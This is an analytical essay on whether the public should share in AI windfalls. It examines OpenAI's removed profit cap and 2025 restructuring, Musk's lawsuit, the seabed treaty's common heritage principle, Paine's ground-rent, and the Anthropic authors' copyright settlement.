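Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former employees, law professors and others, quotes many of OpenAI's founding documents. In a 2015 email, Altman suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit and that the people building it should get startup-like pay. OpenAI's articles of incorporation state that its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and they exclude private gain. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and commits OpenAI to a primary duty to humanity.

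Donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit $130.5 million, far too little to pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore get up to $1 billion, and any further return on that stake went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected success to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff, so almost all of a windfall that large would have gone to the nonprofit.

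OpenAI's cap depended on how much people had invested, unlike the brackets of the Windfall Clause. A company that had raised little money could reach such a cap while still fairly small, but one that had raised $100 billion with a cap of 100 times the investment would owe the public nothing until it had paid investors $10 trillion.

OpenAI also left itself room to change the arrangement, writing that it "may update our implementation as the world changes" while staying committed to its mission "legally and personally". A careful reader in 2019 therefore had less reason to rely on the 100x cap than on the mission.

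### How the cap loosened

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor. Microsoft did not take part in the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A lower multiple favoured the nonprofit, but the later investors invested much more. $10 billion capped at five times can return up to $50 billion, the same as $500 million capped at 100 times.

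In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in less than four years and grow fifteenfold in 15 years. Investors would then have been much like lenders charging 20% interest, able to collect what they were owed before the charity received anything.

Altman still described the cap as firm in May 2023, when he told Congress that "binding legal commitments" limited the profits of investors and employees and that the nonprofit kept the rest for the benefit of humanity. According to the Daily Journal, Musk later claimed in court that a $10 billion investment by Microsoft in 2023 had already made OpenAI remove the cap. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and OpenAI has not published the terms that would show which is right.

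### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to transfer its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the corporation and run charitable projects, but would have lost control of the business.

OpenAI's main reason for removing the cap was financial. Its competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, while OpenAI offered capped interests, which were unfamiliar. Investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on the right to withhold some of their money, or reclaim it with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission.

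*Not For Private Gain*, an open letter whose signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. The signatories argued that OpenAI's purpose was never to win a market, and that its founders had chosen a structure that made it harder to compete because they wanted its protections. Removing the cap might move an enormous amount of wealth from humanity to shareholders. They also rejected OpenAI's promise that the deal would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, because the nonprofit would only be exchanging an interest it already owned for shares.

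Their broadest objection was that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. OpenAI partly conceded this point in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It did not concede the point about money, and said it would remove the caps.

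The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also got a warrant, which lets it acquire more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

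The attorneys general had the power to go to court over the deal, and they used it to negotiate conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) have these main terms in common:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
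- The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and its directors may consider nothing else when they decide questions of safety and security.
- A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The company gives the Foundation access to its research, models and staff.

California also required 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Neither state required OpenAI to keep a cap, or the Foundation to keep any particular share of the company. California required the deal to be "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse it. Both states were checking whether the nonprofit got a fair price for its rights, which doesn't settle whether humanity would still receive most of a windfall.

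In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), three of the letter's signatories and a new co-author called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. They could not fully judge the financial side, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the old caps nor the size of the warrant.

### What the nonprofit gave up

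The exchange can still be worked through with an assumed figure for the caps. Let *V* be the total value that the company eventually produces for everyone with a stake in it, and *C* the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps. The nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. If it instead owns a fraction *s* of the shares, it receives *sV*. The cap is worth more to it when

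*V* > *C* / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 26%, the cap is the better deal whenever the company is worth more than about 1.35 times *C*. If investors had put in $100 billion at an average cap of ten times their investment, *C* would be $1 trillion and the threshold would be about $1.35 trillion.

The table shows three values for OpenAI: its valuation when the deal closed, the valuation at which it is now raising money, and the rough value of a company that reliably makes $1 trillion a year. The third column applies the reported 20% annual increase to all capped claims for fifteen years, assuming OpenAI pays none of them in the meantime.

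| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit receives under a fixed cap | Nonprofit receives under a rising cap | Nonprofit receives with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $0 | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $0 | $325 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

If OpenAI has only modest success, the nonprofit is better off with the shares than with a fixed cap. In the windfall case, the shares leave it $13.8 trillion worse off, which is more than a tenth of what the world currently produces in a year. If the company were to end up worth either $500 billion or $20 trillion, the cap would be worth more on average than the shares if the chance of the larger figure exceeded about 0.9%.

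That supports critics such as thezvi, who argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in the company and gave up much of them. But if the cap was due to rise by 20% a year for everyone, the shares are slightly better for the nonprofit even with a windfall, provided it takes fifteen years to arrive. If it takes five, *C* grows only to about $2.5 trillion and the cap would have brought the nonprofit $17.5 trillion. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on unpublished contract terms, and "theft" is a stronger word than the published evidence supports.

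The warrant returns some of the upside to the Foundation. A tenfold rise in the share price over fifteen years is about 16.6% a year, and it would bring the company's value to $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. If the warrant covered one new share for every ten existing ones, the Foundation would receive about $6.2 trillion in the windfall case instead of $5.2 trillion. But the warrant pays only for growth beyond the tenfold price, so however large the warrant is, the other shareholders keep at least 74% of the first $5 trillion, or $3.7 trillion, compared with $1 trillion under the fixed cap.

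OpenAI expects the warrant to make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of its success, but with Microsoft holding 27%, an extra two percentage points would be enough to do that. The Foundation also gets nothing from the warrant if the share price rises tenfold and falls back before the fifteen years end. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, even though it is supposed to be the body that can stop an unsafe release.

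### Whether a capped company would have grown as large

These comparisons assume that the company would be equally valuable under either structure, which OpenAI would deny. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, published in September 2025, board chair Taylor wrote that the restructuring would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. If OpenAI would have run out of money under the old structure, a quarter of a very large restructured company may be worth more than nearly all of the original.

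By the same formula, if the company reaches $20 trillion without the cap, the Foundation receives $5.2 trillion. With a fixed cap of $1 trillion, the Foundation would receive the same amount if the company reached $6.2 trillion. Removing the cap therefore benefits the Foundation in this case only if it more than triples the company's eventual value. If the company reaches just $1.25 trillion, the Foundation receives more without the cap, even if removing it did not increase the company's value.

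Tripling is conceivable, because OpenAI still spends more than it earns, its investors had negotiated a right to take money back, and a developer that loses access to capital in the middle of a race could end up worth very little. However, OpenAI had raised billions of dollars under the cap, including from Microsoft, and part of its later funding was conditional on removing the cap. Those later rounds show what investors preferred when they had the bargaining power, but some investors might still have accepted a capped offer.

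OpenAI could also have loosened the cap instead of removing it. For instance, shareholders might have kept their full proportion of the first $5 trillion, with the Foundation taking 90% of everything above that. Investors who thought a $20 trillion company very unlikely would have lost little by accepting. If they thought it fairly likely, they would have objected, but then the nonprofit's claim on that outcome was already worth a great deal, and the nonprofit should have received much more than 26% for giving it up. Unless there is reason to think investors would have refused any such compromise at any price, the need for capital justifies loosening the cap better than abolishing it.

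Even a fair price for the cap might not have been enough. The cap would have paid out most if AI had made a few shareholders extremely rich, which is also when other people might most need a share. It worked like insurance, and someone who sells their insurance policy at its fair market value is still uninsured. Altman seemed to accept this reasoning when he said that a successful OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that one group of investors should certainly not have it.

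### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that ties property to a charitable purpose. He had given OpenAI $38 million in seed money, and claimed he did so on the condition that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

A donor usually has no right to supervise a charity after giving it money. Fortune (2025) reported that under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's March 2025 ruling, Musk's standing, or legal right to sue, depended on whether his gifts had created a trust. If they had, she was inclined to block OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. In January 2026 she sent the dispute to trial. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk lacked standing because he had donated through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft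 Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

The trial did not settle the claim about the trust. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The limit was three years. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations themselves. Musk said that he would appeal, but no court seems to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026.

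The time limit on suing makes it hard to defend a public share that shrinks gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to show any harm, because the company was then promising nearly all of any windfall to charity. By the time the company was openly moving to remove the caps, the jury thought it was too late to sue. As the discussion of the Windfall Clause showed, a similar time limit in Delaware would instead protect the public's share by stopping shareholders from challenging an old contract.

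Musk was also an odd representative for the public. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and his own company stood to gain if OpenAI was weakened. His interests don't make the claim wrong, but if courts let only major donors sue, the plaintiff is likely to be someone rich with interests of his own.

### Who can act for humanity

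Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The law gives this job to a public official because members of the public usually cannot enforce a charity's duties themselves. The attorney general of a state with about a million people therefore represents the nurse in Malawi, but the nurse can't vote for her, dismiss her or appeal against her decisions.

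California's agreement shows that an official in this position also has local constituents to consider. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the Foundation and the company in California, and must warn the attorney general before moving either. The document mentions jobs, economic stimulus and tax revenue for the state. An official elected by Californians may properly care about these benefits, but the terms do nothing for the nurse, and OpenAI may have agreed to them instead of terms that would help her.

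Charity law kept OpenAI's directors from giving the nonprofit's assets away to investors, and the threat of enforcement probably explains much of the difference between the first proposal and the final deal. In January 2025, OpenAI was reportedly considering a stake worth about $30 billion for the nonprofit, and the Foundation ended up with $130 billion and more control. But the law protects a charity's purpose and the value of its property, not any particular formula for sharing profits. If a board exchanges a claim on future profits for shares, and regulators accept the price as fair, the charity has kept its property in another form.

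This also explains how Altman could truthfully call the cap "binding" two years before OpenAI announced its removal. Investors couldn't take more than the cap without the nonprofit's agreement, but the nonprofit was free to agree. Under a Windfall Clause, the company would owe the money to an outside distributor, which could refuse to release the company from the contract. At OpenAI, the nonprofit due to receive the money also controlled the company due to pay it, and Altman was both the company's chief executive and a member of the nonprofit's board. Independent advisers reviewed the terms, but the change didn't require the consent of a recipient independent of the company.

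The new safeguards have a similar weakness. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's board can give up the special shares that carry its control. The attorney general and OpenAI can end California's agreement by written consent, without asking anyone else.

The nurse still had a stronger claim of justice against OpenAI than against an ordinary company. The first investors had agreed to the cap, so they could not complain that it upset their expectations, and profits above it were never theirs. Taking those profits from the nonprofit without fair compensation would have wronged the people it held them for. Whether that happened depends on the old caps and the size of the warrant, and she cannot find out either. Even if the cap had stayed, she would have depended on the nonprofit's directors to choose a project that helped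 her, as she still does.

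## The deep seabed treaty and the idea of common heritage

The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's cap offered outsiders a share only because a company chose to promise one. The nurse in Malawi would have a better argument if she had already owned part of what the company used to make its money. International law treats the minerals of the deep ocean floor in roughly this way, as the common heritage of mankind. They belong to humanity as a whole, and whoever profits from them must share the gains.

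The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, covers the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction, known as the Area. Parts of this seabed hold lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Articles 136 and 137, reproduced in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, bar states from claiming sovereignty over any of it and bar states, companies and people from appropriating it. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. The Authority licenses companies to explore and mine, and a company that follows its rules may sell the metal it brings up. Article 140 requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, with special attention to developing countries, and requires the Authority to share the financial gains fairly. Nearby articles make states answerable for damage by the companies they sponsor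 and reserve the Area for peaceful purposes.

The principle dates from a 1970 United Nations General Assembly resolution. The treaty's preamble mentions the needs of developing countries "whether coastal or land-locked", so Malawi's lack of a coast does not affect the nurse's claim. Like the Windfall Clause, the treaty settled who should benefit before anyone had made a profit.

### How rich states changed the terms

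The 1982 text placed heavy demands on mining companies. A company had to offer its technology on commercial terms to the Authority's own mining business, the Enterprise, if the Enterprise couldn't buy it on the open market. The company also owed $1 million a year from the day it got a contract. Once it was producing, it could pay either a royalty alone or a lower royalty plus a share of its profits. The profit share had brackets, like the Windfall Clause, but they were based on the company's return on investment. The rate started at 35% and reached 70% in later years for the part of the profit above a 20% return.

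The United States voted against the treaty, and Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. President Ronald Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, among other things. Other industrial countries signed but put off ratifying, so the treaty was about to take effect without most of the states that had the money and equipment to mine.

A second agreement, in 1994, changed the terms and brought in most of the countries that had stayed out. The Enterprise and developing countries now have to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures. The agreement also dropped the million-dollar fee and the profit brackets, and payments must now fall within the range that miners pay on land for similar minerals. The largest contributors to the Authority's budget got seats on its Finance Committee, which decides by consensus, and the sharing rules must be based on the committee's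 advice. Britain and Germany then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never approved the treaty.

Both versions of the treaty describe the seabed as belonging to all of humanity, and the wording of the common heritage principle did not change. But humanity's share fell from as much as 70% of the highest profits to an ordinary mining royalty. That may have been a sensible trade, since a 70% share yields nothing if there are no profits. Still, the change shows that the principle does little to determine how much humanity receives.

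### Why nobody has received any money

No company has yet mined the Area commercially, so there has been no mining revenue to share. The Authority's Council approved no mining at its March 2026 meeting, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026), and the rules on mining and on sharing the benefits remained unfinished. Work on the mining rules began in 2014, according to the NUS Centre for International Law, which notes that the treaty also requires sharing rules before mining can start. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reported that the sharing rules were still at an early stage in December 2025. The Finance Committee is working on formulas for dividing the money among countries and on an alternative, a Common Heritage Fund that would preserve value for later generations, according to the International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a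 shared future*.

The refusal of rich states explains only part of this delay. Mining several kilometres under water is expensive, and in trials it has sharply reduced animal life on the seabed. About 40 countries want a moratorium. Owners are entitled to leave their property unused, and these countries may consider that the best use of a common heritage.

If mining starts, the payments could be tiny. Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, concluded that the current proposals would return virtually nothing to developing countries. Pacific island states would each get only thousands of dollars a year, according to Greenpeace Australia Pacific's *Pacific nations would be paid only thousands for deep sea mining* (2026). Greenpeace commissioned the study and campaigns against seabed mining, but the general point is hard to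 dispute, since even $1 billion a year in royalties would be only about 12 cents for each person in the world.

In March 2026 the Council discussed taking a share of the profit when a company sells its mining rights, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026). Without such a rule, a company could keep the whole gain by selling a valuable site before production began. The Windfall Clause has a similar gap.

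### American licences outside the treaty

The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up the process, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. It expected a decision on both an exploration licence and a mining permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Another firm, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early step in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

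Conservation groups have sued over NOAA's certification of The Metals Company's application. They argue that the agency withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Because they are relying on the American statute's procedures, a court could agree with them and delay the licence without deciding whether the minerals belong to humanity.

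A company from Canada, which has ratified the treaty, is using a subsidiary in a non-member state to get around it. A Windfall Clause could cover subsidiaries, but a treaty binds only states. Members could still make the metal harder to sell by refusing to treat it as the company's property, since Article 137 forbids them to recognise mineral claims made outside the treaty's rules.

The United States charges for minerals on its own seabed. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a company bid $6 million for exploration leases covering 31.5 million acres of federal waters. That is about 19 cents an acre, and the treaty gives other countries no share of it. The legal right of anyone outside the United States to claim part of a mineral deposit therefore depends on which side of a maritime boundary the deposit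 lies.

### Paine's ground-rent

The moral argument for common heritage also extends to land. In 1797 Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, applied it to farmland in *Agrarian Justice*. He argued that nobody made the earth, so everyone had an equal claim to it in its natural state. Farming made land far more valuable, and whoever did the work was entitled to the added value. But nobody can separate the improvements from the land itself, so farmers and their heirs came to own both, and everyone else lost their share of the land without compensation. Paine concluded that each landowner owes the community a ground-rent for the land, but not for the improvements.

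Paine blamed the system rather than the owners of his day, but he thought a debt existed anyway. His view is one explanation of how people can owe something when nobody has done wrong. He described the debt as "not charity but a right, not bounty but justice". Both rich and poor would get the money because it replaced an inheritance that both had lost.

Paine then worked out the sums for England:

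- The country's property was worth £1,300 million, by Prime Minister William Pitt's estimate. Paine assumed that all of it passed to new owners by death once every thirty years, or £43.3 million a year.
- Paine thought cultivation had made land ten times as valuable, and put nature's part of each inheritance at a tenth. Estates that went to distant relatives or strangers would pay about another tenth. £30 million taxed at 10% and £13.3 million at 20% would raise £5.67 million a year.
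- The fund would pay £15 to each person who turned 21 and £10 a year to everyone over fifty. After allowing for people who would decline the money, Paine put the cost at £5.35 million. The rest would support younger people who were blind or disabled.

Paine taxed personal property as well as land, for the separate reason that nobody can grow rich without society.

Thomas Spence, a more radical contemporary, thought a tenth was too little. In *Thomas Paine on Agrarian Justice*, he asked whether the proprietors alone had worked to improve the land, or whether labourers and their forefathers had done some of the work. His objection concerns the other nine-tenths, because even if nature's part is small, the current owner did not necessarily make everything else.

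### An equal share or enough to live on

Modern philosophers have extended Paine's argument to the whole world, but they disagree about what the common owners can claim. Steiner (2011), in *The Global Fund*, argues that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of all natural resources, because nobody produced them. Each state would pay a 100% tax on the unimproved value of its territory, meaning the market value minus whatever human effort had added. Thomas Pogge would instead put a flat tax on the use of resources and spend the revenue on ending severe poverty. *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011) compares the two schemes.

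Mathias Risse defends a weaker claim. He imagines that the population of the United States has shrunk to two people who can still guard the border electronically. He thinks they should surely let others in, which suggests that people elsewhere have some claim to the land. But in Risse (2012), *A Précis of On Global Justice*, the claim extends only to the opportunity to meet one's basic needs, either by using the earth's resources or under a property system that provides the same opportunity. If the nurse's salary and her country's institutions already give her that opportunity, common ownership gives her no further claim, however large the windfall.

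Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, doubts that Risse's common ownership is ownership at all. An owner can normally exclude others and collect rent, and Risse's argument establishes neither right. Abizadeh argues that it establishes only that the rules of any property system must not stop people from meeting their basic needs. This seems right as a reading of Risse's premises. Since nobody made the oceans, nobody can claim them as an achievement, but showing that everyone owns an equal part requires a further argument.

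Abizadeh describes a third possibility, joint ownership, in which the owners manage their property through a collective procedure such as majority voting. The seabed treaty comes closest to this. Its members agreed on a body to make decisions for them and postponed deciding how to divide the money. This made agreement possible in 1982 and is one reason the rules remain unfinished.

Even people who want much more global equality may reject Steiner's equal shares. *Natural Resources* argues that nothing about natural resources calls for dividing their benefits equally while ignoring people's other advantages. On that view, the nurse should get more than a Norwegian with the same theoretical share in the earth, because she has less of everything else.

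### How much of an AI windfall comes from nature

AI companies use natural resources. Their data centres need electricity, land and water, their chips contain metals, and some of their customers reach them over radio spectrum, which nobody made. Common ownership of these resources would support a charge on their economic rent, meaning the income from them above the cost of bringing them into use.

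That charge would be small beside a windfall, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the company with profits of 2% of world output, about $2.34 trillion a year, used a tenth of the electricity the world now generates. That is about 3,000 terawatt hours, which would cost $180 billion at $60 per megawatt hour. Most of that price pays for power stations, fuel extraction and cables. If a fifth of it were rent, which is only a guess, the rent would be $36 billion a year. The largest spectrum auction ever held, in the United States in 2021, raised about $81 billion for fifteen-year licences, or $5.4 billion a year. Phone companies bought most of those licences, but even counting the full amount would bring the total to only about $41 billion a year. This is less than 2% of the company's profit, or around $5 for each person in the world. Including raw metals would add little, because most of a chip's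 price pays for design and manufacturing.

If the AI company pays the market price for electricity, even this money isn't part of its profit, because the rent has gone to whoever owns the gas field or the river. The nurse's claim is then against that owner, and it would be the same if an aluminium smelter had used the electricity. She has a claim against the AI company only if it got the resource too cheaply, for instance through subsidised power or free water.

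*Defending Paine's agrarian justice and the "Ground-rent"* replies to the objection that nature contributes too little to matter by arguing that the ground-rent also justifies taxing part of the value of the labour people apply to natural resources. An AI company would earn nothing without electricity, but it would also earn nothing without its engineers or its chips. If the supplier of each necessary input were entitled to all the value that depends on it, the entitlements would add up to far more than the whole profit. Another argument is needed to establish how much of the jointly produced value belongs to the owners of nature.

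AI could make this argument for sharing more important. If machines do most work cheaply, land, energy and minerals may be the main things still scarce, and their owners could collect a much larger share of world income. Steiner's tax would then raise a great deal of money, but it would come from landowners and resource-rich states rather than AI developers, which might not be very profitable.

### Pope Leo XIV on algorithms and data

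The main difficulty in applying Steiner's and Risse's arguments to AI is that both start from things nobody produced, whereas thousands of engineers may spend years building an AI model.

Catholic teaching offers a case for sharing that covers things people make as well as things they find. The Church holds that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family, a principle it calls the universal destination of goods. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (formal teaching letter) by Pope Leo XIV, applies the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. Leo accepts private property but describes it as subordinate, a way of managing goods so that they serve everyone better. If property has that purpose, an owner who keeps a vital technology from the poor misuses it, even if they created it.

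This principle covers the whole windfall but doesn't specify a share. Applying it to AI, Leo demanded universal access to the technology and to the education needed to use it. The Berggruen Institute, in *Pope Leo AI Wealth Must Be Universally Shared*, interpreted the letter as a call to distribute AI wealth, which goes somewhat further than those demands. The institute also noted that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah appeared with the Pope to introduce the letter. A company could meet much of what Leo asked by making its models free for poor users, without sharing any profit.

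People who don't believe in a divine gift can still accept part of the argument. Risse thinks reason alone can show that the earth belongs to humanity in common, because nobody made it, but that reasoning doesn't extend to algorithms, which people make. Abizadeh's limit on property does apply to them, because people created the laws protecting patents and company shares, just as they created the laws protecting land. If those laws kept people from meeting basic needs, they would be unjust whatever they protected. This limit is easier to apply to AI than the claim of common ownership, but it justifies sharing only enough to meet basic needs, and it places demands on governments first.

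Leo also remarked that AI systems are "cultivated" more than built, since developers set up a framework in which the intelligence grows. Paine would have asked who owned the soil, and for an AI model the nearest thing to soil is the text and other data it learned from, which people also made. Risse's *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023) tries to close this gap between natural resources and human-made data by using Hugo Grotius's seventeenth-century argument about the open sea to defend collective ownership of the patterns in people's data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount that René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. But such claims depend on what people have contributed or inherited from one another, and very little on nature.

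### A treaty without the strongest states

The seabed regime is a poor test of whether powerful states would hand over money they owed, because no payment has ever fallen due. It is better evidence about bargaining, because the states with the capital and technology determined what everyone else could demand by refusing to join. Their refusal got the profit brackets and forced technology transfer removed, and the United States still did not join.

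An AI treaty would start from a weaker position than the seabed treaty did. In 1982 no company was mining the deep seabed, so no investor had to give up an existing business. AI models are already private property, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are all American. Other countries could still license seabed mines and share the royalties if the United States refused to mine under the treaty, but most AI profits would be out of reach if it refused to share them.

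The law of the sea offers one precedent for sharing without common ownership. Under Article 82, a coastal state that extracts minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay a share through the Authority, even though it has exclusive rights to them. The payments start in the sixth year of production at 1% of the value and rise to 7%. An AI treaty could similarly leave the companies and their models in private hands and require the states that tax them to pass on a percentage.

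If the United States stayed out, other countries would also have some leverage, because AI companies want to sell to their citizens. These countries could tax those sales and put part of the revenue into a common fund. Malawi's market is too small for such a tax to raise much, so the nurse would depend on larger countries to share what they collect.

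## Payment for the human knowledge that AI is built on

Nature contributes little to an AI company's profit, but people wrote the enormous amount of text that its models learn from, and some of them have begun to be paid. In late November 2026, Anthropic's first payments under a $1.5 billion copyright settlement reached book authors, at $2,203.56 per work, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. These payments cover something much narrower than the knowledge inside AI models.

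### What Anthropic paid for

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic on behalf of copyright owners whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train models on legally purchased books but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic still faced a trial over its library of more than seven million pirated books. HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic had kept many of them whether or not it used them for training.

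Under this ruling, books are very cheap training material. Anthropic could have bought a copy of each of the 482,460 works listed in the settlement for less than $10 million, at $20 each, and it would have owed the authors nothing more for training on them. Other courts may rule differently. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic has stated that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. If so, the payments are unrelated to what the pirated copies added to its revenue.

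Owners claimed 440,490 of the listed works, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates that each should receive about $3,127 after legal fees and other costs. If a book is still under contract, its author and publisher each get half by default. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, expects about $21 million. Books without a registered copyright get nothing, which excludes many authors. The payment per work is about four times the legal minimum of $750 and a small fraction of the $150,000 maximum for deliberate infringement.

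The $1.5 billion payment equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Because the payment is corrective, the authors would receive the same amount even if Anthropic made a trillion dollars next year. They gave up only their claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied the listed books up to August 25, 2025, so they can still sue over the models' outputs or anything Anthropic does later.

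The nurse in Malawi has no registered book on the list. If she has a claim to payment for knowledge, she shares it with a great many other people.

### The argument for a collective claim

Several writers have argued that people in general have a claim on wealth that rests on social inheritance, the knowledge and institutions that earlier generations left behind. They put the argument in different ways, but applied to AI it runs roughly as follows:

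1. No company could build a highly profitable AI model without a vast stock of human knowledge and writing.
2. Past generations built most of this stock, and living people all over the world maintain it and add to it.
3. The company has not fully paid for what it takes from the stock.
4. Anyone who deliberately makes money from what others built together owes them a fair return.
5. Nobody can work out what each person contributed, and the dead cannot collect, so the return should go to everyone alive.
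6. The company therefore owes everyone a share of its profit.

The first premise is hard to deny. OpenAI stated in a legal filing that it "would be impossible" to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Uncopyrighted material matters too. The other premises are more disputable, and even if all of them are true, they don't determine how large the share should be.

### How much income comes from the past

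In *Unjust Deserts*, Alperovitz and Daly (2008) attribute up to 90% of current economic output to our collective inheritance. In an excerpt from the book, *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, they point out that output per hour of work in the United States has risen about fifteenfold since 1870. If people today work no harder and are no cleverer than people were then, fourteen-fifteenths of what a worker now produces in an hour, or 93%, must come from something else, which Alperovitz and Daly think is mainly knowledge. They also cite the economists Robert Solow, who attributed nearly 90% of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change in a broad sense, and William Baumol, who credited innovation since 1870 with nearly 90% of current output.

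Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar figure by asking why people in rich countries earn far more than people in poor ones. He thought the main cause was social capital, which includes stored knowledge, organisational skill and privileged connections, and not laziness among the poor. He guessed that social capital produces at least 90% of income in a country like the United States. By that reasoning, a flat income tax of 90% would return the money to its real owners. Simon proposed 70%, half of it for existing government programmes and half for a payment of about $8,000 a year to every inhabitant. Earners would keep 30% of their income, about three times what he thought they had earned by their own efforts.

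All these estimates show that people would be much poorer without inherited knowledge, but not that 90% of income belongs to everyone. Several inputs can each be necessary for most of a product, which was also a difficulty with Paine's ground-rent. Some of the figures also measure something other than inheritance. Solow's covers all growth that increases in labour and capital could not explain, and Baumol's includes recent inventions whose makers are still alive and may have earned a lot from them.

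Simon's method creates another problem for the nurse. He measured social capital as what rich societies have and poor ones lack, and he described it as the joint property of a society's own members. On that reading, Americans would own the social capital behind an American AI company, and Malawians would not. Simon deliberately left justice between nations aside. But he also saw no moral basis for an inalienable right to inherit resources, including knowledge and connections passed down through families, and it's hard to see why inheriting them through citizenship would be any more justified.

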